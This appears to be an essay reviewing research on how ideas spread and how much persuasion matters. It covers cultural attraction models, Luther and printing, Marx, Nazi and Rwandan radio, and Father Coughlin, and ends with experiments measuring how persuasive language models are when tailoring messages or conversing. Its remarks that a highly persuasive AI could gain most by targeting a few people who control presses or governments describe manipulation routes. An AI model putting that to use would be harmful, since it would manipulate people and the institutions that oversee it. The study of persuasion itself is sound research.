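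Researchers searched a large archive of anthropological reports and found bloodletting in many unrelated societies, which used it for different illnesses and in different ways. Most of these societies can't have got it from Greek or Roman doctors. The researchers then ran transmission chains, in which each person retells a story to the next, in the United States, where bloodletting is not an ordinary treatment. Stories about bloodletting survived longer than stories about some other common therapies, and the versions that survived best were also the most widespread worldwide. In another experiment, a story about somebody accidentally cutting himself could turn into one about a cure by bloodletting.

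These results fit the theory well, because the idea reappeared even where the original story didn't contain it. But Americans have mostly heard of bloodletting from history lessons and films, so the participants may have been recalling something they already knew. Remembering a good story about bloodletting is also different from agreeing to be bled.

Morin also studied where people look in painted portraits. Babies and adults both prefer faces that look straight at them. In Renaissance Europe, younger painters produced more portraits with a direct gaze than their elders had, even though some of those elders were famous. Morin takes this as a sign that the appeal of a direct gaze outweighed the masters' prestige.

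Acerbi and Mesoudi observe that two processes could have produced the trend towards a direct gaze in portraits. Painters may have changed the style they learned, or they may have faithfully copied the most successful portraits, which happened to have a direct gaze. Morin concedes this. The first process would be harder for a persuader to counter, because each new painter would change the style again even if the sitters in every available portrait looked away.

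### Can other people's influence outweigh an attractor?

Sperber argued that the changes people make while learning are strong enough to overwhelm the effects of choosing whom to copy. In *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*, Henrich and Boyd (2002) accepted for the sake of argument that people copy badly and that attractors are strong, but showed that his conclusion doesn't follow.

One model of how beliefs spread uses two ideas of the moon as its example, that it is a conscious being with moods and that it is a big rock. People could hold an idea in between, such as that the moon's emotions control 23% of its colour, but hardly anybody would find it natural. In the model, a belief is a number from 0 (a being) to 1 (a rock). A learner who sees someone with a value below 0.6 ends up halfway between that value and 0, and one who sees a higher value ends up halfway between it and 1. Learners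 are also slightly more likely, by 5% at most, to learn from someone with a high value.

In a simulation with 200 people, the attractors soon eliminated the intermediate beliefs, leaving two. After that, only weak selection, in the form of a small preference for certain teachers, still pushed the population in a consistent direction, and the rock belief prevailed. This preference raises the odds of holding that belief by 5% each round, so if 40% of people start with it, 88% will hold it after 50 rounds.

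Farm contracts in Illinois have a similar pattern. Almost all landowners and tenant farmers there divide the crop either equally or two to one. Round ratios are easy to remember, which may explain why they don't use ratios like 1.38 to 3.13. But it doesn't explain why one community uses equal shares and another two to one, even though land quality varies a good deal within each.

Henrich and Boyd's second argument is that a community whose members are bad at copying could still keep an unfamiliar belief through conformity, the tendency to adopt whatever most people seem to believe. Suppose learners misjudge what any given person believes 20% of the time. If each learner copied one person, even a unanimous community would have 20% dissenters after one round, and it would soon be split evenly. But if each learner observes ten people and adopts the belief that appears most common among them,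 only about 2% will get it wrong, because a learner would have to misjudge several of the ten.

### Two replies

In Henrich and Boyd's model, the belief that benefits from selection is itself one of the attractors. Claidière and Sperber, who support attraction theory, answered the first argument with a model of smoking, described by Buskell, that separates the two. Learners can smoke from 0 to 30 cigarettes a day and tend to drift towards either 5 or 25, but they prefer to learn from people who smoke 10. Without that preference they cluster around 5 and 25, and when it is very strong they cluster around 10. When both influences matter, some people smoke 10 a day and others end up near the attractors, though not exactly at them. The outcome therefore depends on how strong each influence is, which no general argument can settle.

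Acerbi and de Courson (2025), in *Weak individual preferences stabilize culture*, point out that both of these models let social influence push people towards one particular variant. They instead modelled learners who follow the majority or copy prestigious people, whatever those people believe. In three of their four models, a stable personal preference decided the outcome, however weak it was. Stronger prestige made the preferred variant win sooner, because chance has larger effects when everybody copies a few people. These effects carry the population more quickly to the one state it doesn't leave.

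The exception was conformity in a choice between two options. Suppose that everyone starts with the less attractive option. In each round, each person looks at three others and copies the majority, and 10% of those who hold the less attractive option switch because they personally prefer the other. The preferred option stops spreading at about 14% of the population. If 13% switch in each round, it spreads to everyone. The threshold is 12.5%, so a small change in people's preferences can have no visible effect for years and then transform a society.

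This finding is limited evidence about persuaders because copying in these models has no direction of its own. Personal preferences prevail partly because nothing opposes them consistently. Copying may be similarly undirected when fans imitate everything about a celebrity, from hats to diets, but not when a source pursues one aim for years. Weak preferences can also take a very long time to have an effect. If people's own inclination closes 0.1% of the remaining distance to the preferred position in each round, getting halfway takes almost 700 rounds.

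Morin's reply to Henrich and Boyd is more about psychology than mathematics. He questions their treatment of copying other people and thinking for oneself as separate processes. Many of the errors in medieval manuscripts began as corrections. A scribe who thought a word was wrong replaced it with what he believed the author had written. Sometimes he was mistaken and changed a correct text, but in other places the same reasoning repaired a genuine error.

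Morin also thinks people weigh popularity and prestige alongside other clues instead of following them automatically. Someone might trust a friend's taste in pop music but ignore her enthusiasm for hip-hop. In Morin's view, popularity and prestige override an idea's own appeal only when that appeal is weak.

This is plausible, but it doesn't refute the result about conformity, which requires only that people often go along with the majority, whatever their reason. It does suggest that we should expect conformity more where people can't judge for themselves. People can tell whether a soup needs salt, but most have no way to judge a claim about the afterlife or the money supply, so they may be influenced more by how many others believe it.

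### Does the theory predict anything?

After an idea succeeds, it is easy to say that it must have been an attractor. Buskell shows that researchers have made this easier by using "attractor" in four senses. It can mean a regular way individuals change an idea, a point around which versions cluster, a variant that is becoming more common, or a state in which the mixture of variants stops changing.

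In the smoking model, the attractors in the first sense are always 5 and 25 cigarettes, because learners drift towards those numbers, but 10 can also be an attractor in the second sense. Two researchers using different senses could therefore disagree about where the same population's attractors are and both be right.

The third sense causes the most trouble because it can make explanations circular. If an attractor is any variant that is becoming more common, then "bloodletting spread because it was an attractor" means only that bloodletting spread because it spread. Acerbi and Mesoudi make a related objection to Claidière and colleagues' broad definition, which covers every directional change in culture, including the selection of faithfully copied variants. They prefer to keep the word for cases in which people change an idea as they learn it.

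Predicting an outcome from a factor of attraction requires evidence about that factor that doesn't come from the outcome. The studies above differ in how well they provide it. Psychologists can measure whether babies prefer a direct gaze without studying any paintings, and whether people find rising lines easy to learn without running a chain. But a researcher who works out people's prior from where a chain ended can't then cite that ending as proof that chains converge to the prior. The bloodletting study falls in between, because the practice was already known to be widespread before the experiments, but the stories could still have failed to survive in them.

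The theory also implies that chains with different starting points should end up in the same place. When AI systems relayed passages about sweeteners, the passages converged in how certain they sounded. The facts did not converge when people discussed triclosan. Their chains all began with the same articles but ended on different subjects. Supporters could call each of these subjects an attractor, but the theory could explain any result if they were free to add attractors.

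Morin accepts that there is no general rule for what makes a tradition attractive and that researchers have to find the reasons case by case. So the theory can currently predict the direction of change where someone has already measured what people find easy or appealing, but not which new ideas a society will adopt.

### Pushing with or against what people expect

Retelling adds less to a source's influence when the idea is unfamiliar, because the idea drifts as people pass it on. Suppose each person who hears a message leads, on average, half a person more to hear it. Faithful retelling would add 100% to the message's direct effect, while retelling that keeps 80% of the change in belief at each step would add 67%. This loss is modest, and since most messages online travel at most one step from their source, a shortage of people willing to pass them on usually limits a source's influence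 more than drift does. Drift matters most for ideas that spread through retelling over many years, such as folk remedies and religious beliefs.

By contrast, retelling does not change a message that matches what people already expect. On the scale used earlier, it starts at 0 and stays there. If people would have believed the same thing anyway, the source's reach is zero, even though historians who found the message unchanged a century later could conclude that its author had shaped the thinking of a whole society.

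Some societies adopted bloodletting without the ancient medical books that recommended it to Europeans, which suggests that many Europeans would have let blood in any case. The doctors who wrote those books probably influenced when people did it and from which vein. A historian who studied only Europe might reasonably attribute the whole practice to their authority.

A source can still matter when it agrees with people's inclinations. Claidière and colleagues compare some cultural behaviour to contagious laughter, which people are ready to produce but somebody has to set off. The person who laughs first has an effect, even if anyone else in the room could have done the same. Where there are two attractors, as with the moon, a source can make a lasting difference by moving people from one to the other. Those people will then retell their new belief in a stable form, whereas a compromise between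 the two would soon change as it was retold.

Some sources can also change which forms people drift towards. The Qing emperors gave men in China a strong reason to wear a braid, whether or not they found it beautiful or knew what it meant, and anyone who learned the style from his neighbours had the same reason to keep it. A government can do something similar with a tax or a school curriculum, and a company with the design of a product, but an author who has only words must rely on other people to make such changes.

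## What carried influential texts and speeches through past societies

Martin Luther and Karl Marx started with little more than words, and both changed whole societies. But we remember them because their words spread, and we can't learn why by studying only authors whose words spread. Inferring from their success that they were extraordinarily persuasive would be survivorship bias.

Suppose that 1,000 pamphlets appear in a century and 20 of them are brilliant. If a brilliant pamphlet has a 20% chance of becoming famous and an ordinary one has a 2% chance, about 4 brilliant pamphlets and 20 ordinary ones will become famous. A historian who reads only those 24 will find that most are ordinary and may conclude that quality hardly matters, although it raised a pamphlet's chances tenfold. Another historian may think that all 24 had something special. To learn how much quality mattered, either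 would also have to read some of the 976 forgotten pamphlets.

Before the Reformation, other critics of the Church had grievances like Luther's, but the authorities crushed their movements or confined them to isolated sects. *Multiplex Network Ties and the Spatial Diffusion of Radical Innovations* (Becker, Hsiao and colleagues, 2020) lists among them Peter Waldo in the twelfth century, John Wyclif in the fourteenth and Jan Hus in the early fifteenth. The grievances alone therefore don't explain Luther's success. He may have expressed them better than Hus did, but he also had the printing press, and an Ottoman advance into central Europe was keeping Catholic armies busy.

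In *Printing and Protestants*, Rubin (2012) warns that books from regions devastated in the Thirty Years War were less likely to survive, so counts of existing copies may misrepresent what people once read. His main analysis records only whether a city had a press.

### Printers and the Reformation

Johannes Gutenberg introduced printing with movable type in Mainz around 1450. Between 1517 and 1520, Luther's 30 publications sold more than 300,000 copies. Transport was expensive and there was no copyright, so a pamphlet usually spread when one copy reached the next town and a printer there made more. Many pamphlets had about eight pages, which made them cheap and easy to hide. People who could read often read them aloud to those who couldn't.

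By 1530, 70% of the leading German-speaking printing centres of the 1470s had turned Protestant, compared with about a third of all German-speaking cities. The difference may not be due to printing, because printers preferred large towns with many educated customers, and such towns might have turned Protestant anyway. But the Church was also one of the printers' best customers, so they often settled in bishops' cities, where reformers faced the strongest opposition. This makes printing's effect look smaller in the comparison.

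Rubin first compared cities with and without a printing press in 1500, allowing for their size, location, universities, bishops and political status. Cities with a press were 9.4 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1560 and 11.0 points more likely by 1600. He found no clear difference for 1530, when a propaganda effect should have been strongest.

Rubin then tried to remove the remaining bias with instrumental variables. Most early printers had worked with Gutenberg or his partners, and they kept their way of casting metal type secret, so printing spread outwards from Mainz. A city's distance from Mainz therefore helps predict whether it had a press. If that distance had no other connection with religion, the differences in printing it caused are almost as good as random. By this estimate, a press made a city 52.1 percentage points more likely to be Protestant in 1530, 43.6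 points in 1560 and 28.7 points in 1600. The version he published in 2014 puts the effect at 29 points or more by 1600.

The figure for 1530 depends heavily on the assumption about distance, since the simpler comparison showed no effect. Cities near Mainz might have been open to reform for some other reason, such as the traffic on the Rhine. Rubin found that distance from Mainz did not predict which cities had bishops, governed themselves or grew fastest, but he couldn't check how many people could read before printing arrived. The direction of the effect is believable, but its estimated size of 52 points is harder to trust because it relies on distance from a single city.

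Luther needed printers who were willing to publish him. Naked Capitalism's *Media, Markets and Institutional Change* (2015) describes research on more than 190 cities and towns, 55 of which had printing before 1517. Cities with more competing printing firms produced more Protestant works, even among cities whose earlier output had been similar in size and subject. Competition gave printers a reason to sell whatever people would buy, whether or not they agreed with it. A city council could also pressure a single printer more easily than several.

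### Luther's letters, visits and students

Konstanz and Überlingen lie eight miles apart on opposite sides of Lake Constance, about 400 miles from Luther's university town of Wittenberg. Both were self-governing and similar in size, and neither had a printing press in 1500. Konstanz was the seat of a bishop, which should have made it harder to convert. But Konstanz had exchanged two letters with Luther and sent five students to Wittenberg. One of them, Thomas Blarer, came home in 1523, joined a group of reformers and won a seat on the city council. The city adopted the Reformation in 1527 and drove out its bishop. Überlingen, which had sent no students and exchanged no letters, burned Luther's books, arrested Lutheran preachers and stayed Catholic.

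Becker and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 300 cities of the Holy Roman Empire. They recorded which places Luther had sent letters to and which he had visited by the end of 1522, before any city formally adopted his reforms. They also recorded where students who enrolled at Wittenberg from 1517 to 1522 came from. The last column of the table adjusts for printing, population, universities, bishops, distance from Wittenberg and other differences between cities.

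| Tie to Luther | Protestant by 1530, with the tie | Without it | Adjusted difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter from Luther | 46% | 17% | 13.6 |
| Visit from Luther | 50% | 16% | 18.6 |
| Students at Wittenberg | 38% | 7% | 9.7 |
| Any of these | 36% | 6% | 12.4 |

More than half of the raw gap in the last row disappears after the adjustment, and some of the rest may reflect differences that nobody recorded, such as existing sympathy for Luther. Students who enrolled in the five years before 1517 made no measurable difference to their home towns. Perhaps students came home as reformers only if they had heard Luther attack the Church. But families who already sympathised with him may also have been the ones who sent their sons to Wittenberg once he became notorious.

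Luther's students passed on his ideas with unusual accuracy. The historian Bernd Moeller studied sermons by the first generation of Lutheran preachers and found that they kept very close to Luther's theology. These preachers had spent years among people who could correct them, whereas the peasants who appealed to Luther's work on Christian freedom had read or heard a pamphlet.

Becker and colleagues simulated the Reformation on a map of trade routes between 328 cities to see how Luther's personal ties might have combined with ordinary contact between towns. Each simulation began with seven Protestant cities, Wittenberg and six nearby. In one version, a city converted once two of its trading neighbours had, and the Reformation never spread beyond the original seven because Wittenberg was too poorly connected. In another, only Luther's ties mattered, and each city with a tie had a 32% chance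 of converting, which gave 42 Protestant cities. Combining the two processes gave about 69, compared with the 68 cities on the map that had actually turned Protestant by 1530.

The match is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers tried several conversion rates and 32% was the one that fitted. They defend this rate as lower than the 36% of connected cities that did convert, but their adjusted estimate of Luther's effect is only 12.4 percentage points. The simulation produces 26 Protestant cities at a 10% conversion rate and 47 at 20%, so a rate near the adjusted estimate would account for roughly half of the real total. The finding about trade routes is more robust. Raising the threshold to more than two neighbours made no difference, and giving cities with one Protestant neighbour a 10% chance of converting still produced only about 13 Protestant cities.

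Luther's ideas met resistance in some cities with ties to him. In Antwerp, Amsterdam and Utrecht, the Habsburg rulers of the Low Countries had local magistrates censor his books and arrest preachers, some of whom were executed.

### Marx before and after 1917

Luther himself had to win over many of the people who spread his ideas, whereas the most powerful institution to spread Marx's ideas, the Soviet state, was founded 34 years after Marx died.

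In *The Mainstreaming of Marx* (2023), Magness and Makovi argue that the Russian Revolution made Marx a central figure in academic life. They counted 198 mentions of Marx in 11 scholarly journals before 1917, about the same as for Henry George, an American advocate of taxing land whom far fewer people read today. The philosopher Herbert Spencer had 407 mentions and Adam Smith had 805. A century later, the *Communist Manifesto* appeared on 7,057 university reading lists in one large database, about as many as Plato's *Republic*.

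To estimate what would have happened without the Revolution, they used a technique called synthetic control. They drew up a list of 227 authors and used a computer to find a weighted mixture of those other than Marx that books had mentioned about as often as Marx until 1917. This "synthetic Marx" estimates how often books would have mentioned Marx after 1917 without the Revolution. Suppose the mixture were 60% Ferdinand Lassalle and 40% Karl Rodbertus, two rival German socialists. If Lassalle later had 10 mentions in some quantity of text and Rodbertus 5, the synthetic Marx would have 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8. If the real Marx had 20, the estimated effect of the Revolution would be 12 mentions.

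Magness and Makovi used a synthetic control to estimate how often books in English would have mentioned Marx without the Russian Revolution. From 1917 to 1932, books mentioned him noticeably more often than that estimate. Magness and Makovi think he would have remained an important author for socialists without the revolution, but with more competition from other radicals.

The historian Joseph Francis disputes this in *From Synthetic Marx to Synthetic Kafka* (2025). He argues that synthetic control is the wrong tool for the question and that its results, if anything, contradict the claim that Marx was little known before 1917. Magness and Makovi replied that Francis had counted some journal citations more than once. *Synthetic Karl Marx and His Clumsy Critic* (2025) reports further tests in which their result held.

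The method requires that the Revolution did not affect how often the other authors were mentioned, but Magness and Makovi also suggest that Soviet support for Marx crowded out rival socialists. The more mentions those rivals lost, the more the method exaggerates Marx's gain. In the example, if Lassalle would have had 15 mentions without the Revolution instead of 10, the synthetic Marx should have had 11, and the effect would be 9, not 12.

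Mentions are also a poor measure of persuasion, because an article written out of alarm counts as much as one written out of admiration. After 1917, newspapers that had rarely mentioned Marx began explaining his ideas to readers worried about the Bolsheviks.

The Russian Revolution was connected to Marx's writing, which had deeply persuaded the small group that took power. In the 1890s the economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, a hostile critic, already described Marx's theory as to some extent the official system of socialism. By the time of the Revolution, Lenin and his colleagues had been reading Marx for decades. According to Magness and Makovi, they won power through military events, their opponents' mistakes and a fair amount of luck, rather than by convincing Russians of an economic theory. Power then gave them the means to bring Marx's books to everyone else. The new state founded an institute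 to collect and publish his manuscripts, some of which had never appeared in print, and a government-funded publisher became the main translator of his works.

### Hitler on the platform and on the radio

Adolf Hitler's speeches look like a purer case of persuasion. In *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, Selb and Munzert (2018) chose them because, if campaign speeches ever have large effects, these should have. They collected data on his appearances from 1927 to 1933 and compared changes in the Nazi vote between places where he had spoken and similar places where he hadn't.

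The Forward's *Hitler's Speeches May Not Have Helped Nazis Ascend to Power* quotes researchers' conclusion that the speeches "had a negligible impact on the Nazis' electoral fortunes". The exception was the April 1932 presidential run-off, which Hitler lost. The campaign for it was unusually short, intense and one-sided.

This comparison can detect only the extra votes that a speech won nearby. If newspaper reports of a speech in Hamburg raised the Nazi vote by one percentage point in every German town, Hamburg included, the estimated effect would be zero. The study also doesn't measure how the party would have fared without Hitler, who did more than give speeches. But its results make it unlikely that hearing him in person converted large numbers of voters. The Nazi share of the vote rose from under 3% in 1928 to 37% in July 1932, while unemployment climbed to about six million, and it rose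 even in places he never visited.

Radio in Germany gives a different kind of evidence, because control of it changed hands. Before 1933 the Weimar government controlled the political news on the radio, which favoured the government. *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compared areas with better and worse access to radio. After the government introduced this political news, the Nazi vote grew more slowly in areas with better access. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and took over the broadcasts, and by the election of 5 March the effect had reversed. The listeners and their radio sets had hardly changed in those five weeks, which suggests that the effect depended on who chose the programmes.

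During the Nazi dictatorship, radio helped the party recruit members and encouraged citizens to attack Jews or denounce them to the authorities. Adena and colleagues found that the propaganda worked best in places with a long history of anti-Semitism and had the opposite effect where anti-Semitism had historically been low. The national average would therefore not show that the broadcasts reduced support in some towns.

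### Father Coughlin

The strongest example of a single persuasive speaker may be Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest near Detroit whose radio programme drew 30 million listeners a week in the 1930s. Coughlin supported Franklin Roosevelt in the 1932 presidential election, but by 1936 he was attacking him on air. His programmes mixed attacks on bankers and politicians with anti-Semitism and sympathy for fascism.

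Hills and valleys affect how well a radio signal travels, so two otherwise similar counties could differ in how clearly people heard Coughlin for reasons unrelated to their politics. Wang (2021) used these differences in *Media, pulpit, and populist persuasion*. According to a summary in ScienceNews.dk's *Tianyi Wang*, one standard deviation more exposure (roughly the difference between average reception and reception better than in five out of six places) lowered Roosevelt's share of the 1936 vote by about two percentage points.

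The effect was larger among Catholics and lasted after Coughlin went off the air, whereas the effects of most campaign advertising fade once the advertising stops. Places with more exposure to his broadcasts were also more likely to form a branch of a pro-Nazi organisation, and they bought fewer war bonds during the Second World War. The effect may have lasted because years of weekly listening influence people for longer than a single conversation does, or because Coughlin's listeners kept repeating his views to one another. Wang's comparison can't show which explanation is right.

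Two points would decide a close election, but Roosevelt won this one with about 61% of the vote. Coughlin and other populists had backed a third candidate, who got about 2%, and the effort "failed spectacularly" (Finn, 2016, *Charles Coughlin*). Many people who enjoyed the programme evidently didn't take Coughlin's advice on how to vote. But those who did turned against a president he had earlier urged them to elect, which makes it harder to argue that he only told people what they already thought.

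Other people ended Father Coughlin's broadcasts. According to The Mirror News' *A Look Back at the History of Father Coughlin*, his archbishop ordered him in May 1942 to stop everything except parish work, and he obeyed under threat of losing his priesthood. He stayed at the same church until 1966.

### Rwanda's hate radio

In 1994, extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority organised a genocide against the Tutsi minority that killed an estimated 800,000 to 1 million people. The radio station RTLM called for the killing. Few Rwandans had access to newspapers or television, so radio had little competition.

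In *Propaganda and Conflict: Evidence from the Rwandan Genocide*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) compared villages that could receive the radio station RTLM with villages where hills blocked its signal, and measured participation by the number of people later prosecuted. He attributes about 51,000 perpetrators, or roughly 10% of the violence, to the broadcasts. Killing by organised militias also increased in villages next to those with reception, and this indirect effect was larger than the direct one.

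If that is right, people who never heard the station took part because their neighbours had. Besides persuading listeners, a broadcast may have shown those already willing to attack that others were listening to the same call and that the authorities approved. In a 2012 version of the paper, Yanagizawa-Drott models the station partly as a means of coordination.

In *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2007), the political scientist Scott Straus rejects the common view that RTLM's broadcasts were a primary cause of the genocide, but finds that they had effects that depended on other conditions. He studied who could hear the station, what it broadcast and when, and when the killing began in different places, and he interviewed perpetrators. In a later version of the study, he says that the station did instigate certain attacks, particularly in and around the capital.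 Straus also points out that RTLM belonged to people linked to the regime hardliners who are widely held responsible for organising the killing.

Straus's conclusion and the 10% estimate are compatible. If the estimate is correct, about nine-tenths of the participation would have happened without the station, but the remaining tenth is still 51,000 people. An article described by FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, raises a more damaging objection to the estimate: it questions whether the broadcasts caused listeners to take part at all. A village counted as exposed if the signal reached it, whether or not anybody there owned a radio or tuned in. If hardly anyone listened, something else about those villages would have to explain the difference in participation.

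### What the effective broadcasters had in common

RTLM had little competition, and neither did Nazi radio after January 1933. The one election in which Hitler's speeches clearly helped him followed a one-sided campaign. Coughlin is a partial exception, since Roosevelt was also a gifted broadcaster and Americans could choose among many stations and newspapers.

Each of these broadcasters also had more success with people who were already inclined to listen. Coughlin did better among Catholics, and Hitler in towns with an anti-Semitic past. The Rwandan broadcasts reached a country in the middle of a civil war. Often there was already an organisation that could turn agreement into action, such as a militia or a party that wanted members. The reformers in Konstanz did something similar for Luther when they got one of their own onto the city council. Without such an organisation, someone who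 agreed with a broadcast might not have acted on it.

Nobody can say how much each of these advantages contributed, because there are so few cases and the advantages usually occur together. Survivorship bias also affects this research. Economists study Coughlin because he was famous and because the American terrain makes his effect measurable. Dozens of other preachers bought airtime in the 1930s, and the average effect across all of them would presumably be much smaller.

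### A billion copies of the "Little Red Book"

Governments can expose nearly everyone to a text without making it attractive. The Chinese army first issued *Quotations from Chairman Mao Tse-tung*, known abroad as the "Little Red Book", to its soldiers in 1964. During the Cultural Revolution, the political upheaval that Mao began in 1966, state printers produced more than a billion copies for a population of roughly 750 million, making it one of the most widely circulated books in history.

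Owning the book was weak evidence that someone admired Mao, because being without a copy was dangerous. If 95 in 100 of his admirers owned one, and so did 95 in 100 of the people who privately disliked him, finding a copy in someone's home would give no clue about which group they belonged to. In Überlingen, where the authorities had burned Luther's works, a single pamphlet hidden under a floorboard would have been much stronger evidence of its owner's beliefs.

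Recitation of the book also shows that its words reached people. The historian Daniel Leese describes in *Mao Cult* (2011) how quotations became part of daily routine, even in greetings and in exchanges between shop assistants and customers. People heard the passages constantly, memorised them and repeated them word for word, preserving the text better than any laboratory chain of retellings has. But they had strong reasons to recite the passages whatever they thought of them, since a misquotation could get them into serious trouble.

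People who agreed on Mao's words still disagreed about what to do. By 1967, rival groups of Red Guards, the young activists who had taken up his call, were fighting each other in the streets. Both sides quoted Mao, and many of them certainly believed in him strongly enough to risk their lives, but they disagreed about which of their neighbours were his enemies.

People's actions after the pressure eases are a better clue to their beliefs than what they recited under it. Mao's book praises collective farming, but after his death in 1976 some villages began dividing their fields among households, at first secretly, and by the end of 1983 nearly all had done so. This suggests years of recitation had left no deep attachment to the collective farm. It is not proof, because the new leaders came to support the change, and a farmer could revere Mao and still want his own field.

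### What greater persuasiveness might have changed

Each of these studies took one message and compared places where a press, a student or a radio signal carried it with places where none did. Because the studies didn't vary how persuasive the source was, they show that carriers mattered but not how much persuasiveness did. Also, no human author has been as much more persuasive than every rival as a future AI system might be.

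Luther had some tie to 45% of the 300 cities. If each tie raised a city's chance of conversion by 12.4 percentage points, his ties added about 5.6 points (0.45 × 12.4) to the share of cities that were Protestant by 1530, which was 19%. A tie to every city would have raised that contribution to 12.4 points, and doubling the effect of each existing tie would have raised it to 11.2, so being more persuasive would have helped Luther about as much as being better connected. His ties could have little more than doubled, whereas digital media audiences can differ in size by a factor of hundreds. This rough estimate attributes the whole adjusted difference to Luther and leaves out the influence of converted cities on their neighbours.

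Coughlin's archbishop cut off his message without refuting it, and the magistrates of Antwerp could silence Luther's preachers without out-arguing them. Better arguments would have been less help against this kind of opposition. To get past it, a source would have had to persuade the authorities themselves or find a channel they didn't control.

Luther seems to have understood the value of persuading well-placed people. About 44% of all the letters he wrote up to 1522 went to one man, George Spalatin, secretary and adviser to the ruler of Saxony. Spalatin gently persuaded the prince to protect Luther and let him reshape the university. Without that support, there would have been no students to take his ideas home. Marx, by contrast, never met the readers who mattered most to his later fame. A source exceptionally good at persuading individuals might gain more from persuading a dozen people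 who control a press, a church or a government than from persuading a million ordinary readers. A survey of the general public would then show almost no change until those dozen people acted.

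## How much more persuasive a tailored message is

A pamphlet or a radio speech uses the same words for everybody, but a source can also fit its message to each person. People use "personalisation" for three ways of doing this. Matching means choosing among finished messages by a person's traits. For example, a dentist with several leaflets about flossing could send parents the one about children's teeth. Custom writing means using those traits to produce a new message, such as a letter to a 60-year-old smoker with bad gums. Answering means responding to what someone says, as when a patient complains that floss makes his gums bleed and the dentist explains why.

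Matching and custom writing require information about people before the message goes out, but answering doesn't.

### Choosing among finished messages

Microtargeting is the use of detailed personal data to match campaign messages to voters. It became notorious after the 2016 American presidential election, when the public learned that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had used Facebook data to aim political advertisements at voters.

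Matching can help only if different messages work best on different people. Suppose half of a town's voters are Democrats and half are Republicans. One advertisement moves Democrats by 4 points and Republicans by 2, and another moves Democrats by 1 and Republicans by 3. Showing everyone the first gives an average of 3 points, while showing each party the one that suits it gives 3.5. But if the second advertisement moved Democrats by 3 points and Republicans by 1, the first would work better on both parties, so knowing people's party wouldn't help.

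Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues measured the gain from tailoring in 2022, using video advertisements about a citizenship bill and about universal basic income. According to MIT News's *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think* (2023), they first tested many advertisements on more than 23,000 people and trained a program to predict which would work best on whom. They then showed over 5,000 other people either the advertisement the program chose for them, the one that had done best overall, or a random one. Matching advertisements to people by a single trait, such as party, could be 70% more effective than showing everyone the best advertisement, but using up to four traits added nothing further.

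The gain differed a lot between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment, in which the program could choose which policy to bring up with each person. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that targeting is often a good idea but "clearly not mind control". He also pointed out that a company can see who buys its goods and improve its targeting, whereas a campaign rarely learns whose mind it has changed.

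### Writing a message for one reader

A language model can write a new message for each person, so a campaign no longer needs a stock of advertisements. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), each participant read a message of about 200 words that GPT-4 had written on one of four issues. Some messages used between one and nine of the participant's own traits, such as age and party. Others used the wrong traits, or were general messages written without any personal data. The table gives the change in opinion in percentage points, compared with a control group.

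| Issue | Own traits | Wrong traits | No traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 4.2 | 11.9 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Weighted average | 4.8 | 3.1 | 6.2 |

On China and NATO, the general message was clearly more persuasive than the one tailored to the individual reader, but on average the difference between them could easily be chance. Giving GPT-4 more of the reader's traits made no measurable difference either.

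The averages suggest that instructing the model to tailor its messages may have made them somewhat less persuasive, and that accurate data about the reader only partly made up for this. Hackenburg and Margetts mention that models can reduce a group to its most common opinion and so write in a stereotyped way. A Democrat, for example, might be put off by a message based on GPT-4's stereotype of Democrats.

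*Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) says that other experiments will probably find an advantage for tailored messages, and that the GPT-4 experiment may show the least such models can do. GPT-4 is also much weaker than the models of late 2026.

### Answering what people say

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments on AI persuasion, which tested 19 models on 76,977 people in the UK and 707 political issues. Most participants chatted with a model, for nine minutes on average, but some only read a 200-word message. Conversation was more persuasive than the message by 2.9 points (41%) for GPT-4o and 3.6 points (52%) for GPT-4.5.

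Those gains reflect both the value of responding to the participant and the greater length of a conversation, which leaves room for more material. Across the different instructions the researchers gave the models, each additional factual claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. At that rate, about ten more claims would explain a gain of 3 points, even if none of them related to what the participant had said.

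Two of the instructions asked the model to pay particular attention to the person. "Moral reframing" meant appealing to the person's own values, and "deep canvassing" meant drawing out their views before arguing. Both did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. The instruction to supply facts and evidence did best.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailored messages nor conversations were clearly more persuasive than a general message. They had GPT-4 try to change the views of about 3,700 Americans on immigration or school teaching. It used a general message, a message based on the reader's traits, a six-turn argument, or a six-turn interview that encouraged people to find their own reasons for changing their minds. On average, these moved opinion by roughly 2.5 to 4 points.

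The two results conflict less than they seem to. The American experiments could reliably detect only differences of 2 points or more, and a 41–52% gain on a 3-point effect is only 1.2 to 1.6 points, so the experiments could have missed it. Argyle and colleagues also checked that the main arguments were much the same in every version, so conversation had less chance to be more persuasive by adding new ones.

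Even if a conversation is 52% more persuasive than a short message, the message has the same total effect once it reaches 1.52 times as many people.

### Why people argue less with an AI

An AI can answer objections only if people raise them. In experiments by Geoff Tomaino and S. Jung, a language model always argued against participants' views on a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is better for exercise, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to another person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) explains that participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

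The participants seem to have thought there was little point in trying to change an AI's position, either because it was fixed or because an AI couldn't really hold an opinion at all. Much of the effect of a conversation may therefore come from people keeping their objections to themselves. Someone who does this gives the AI nothing to answer, but he also doesn't rehearse his own side of the argument.

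This may not hold for every subject. Chen and colleagues found their chatbot equally persuasive whether it introduced itself as a human or an AI, and people may care more about defending their political views than their exercise routines.

### Adding personal data to a conversation

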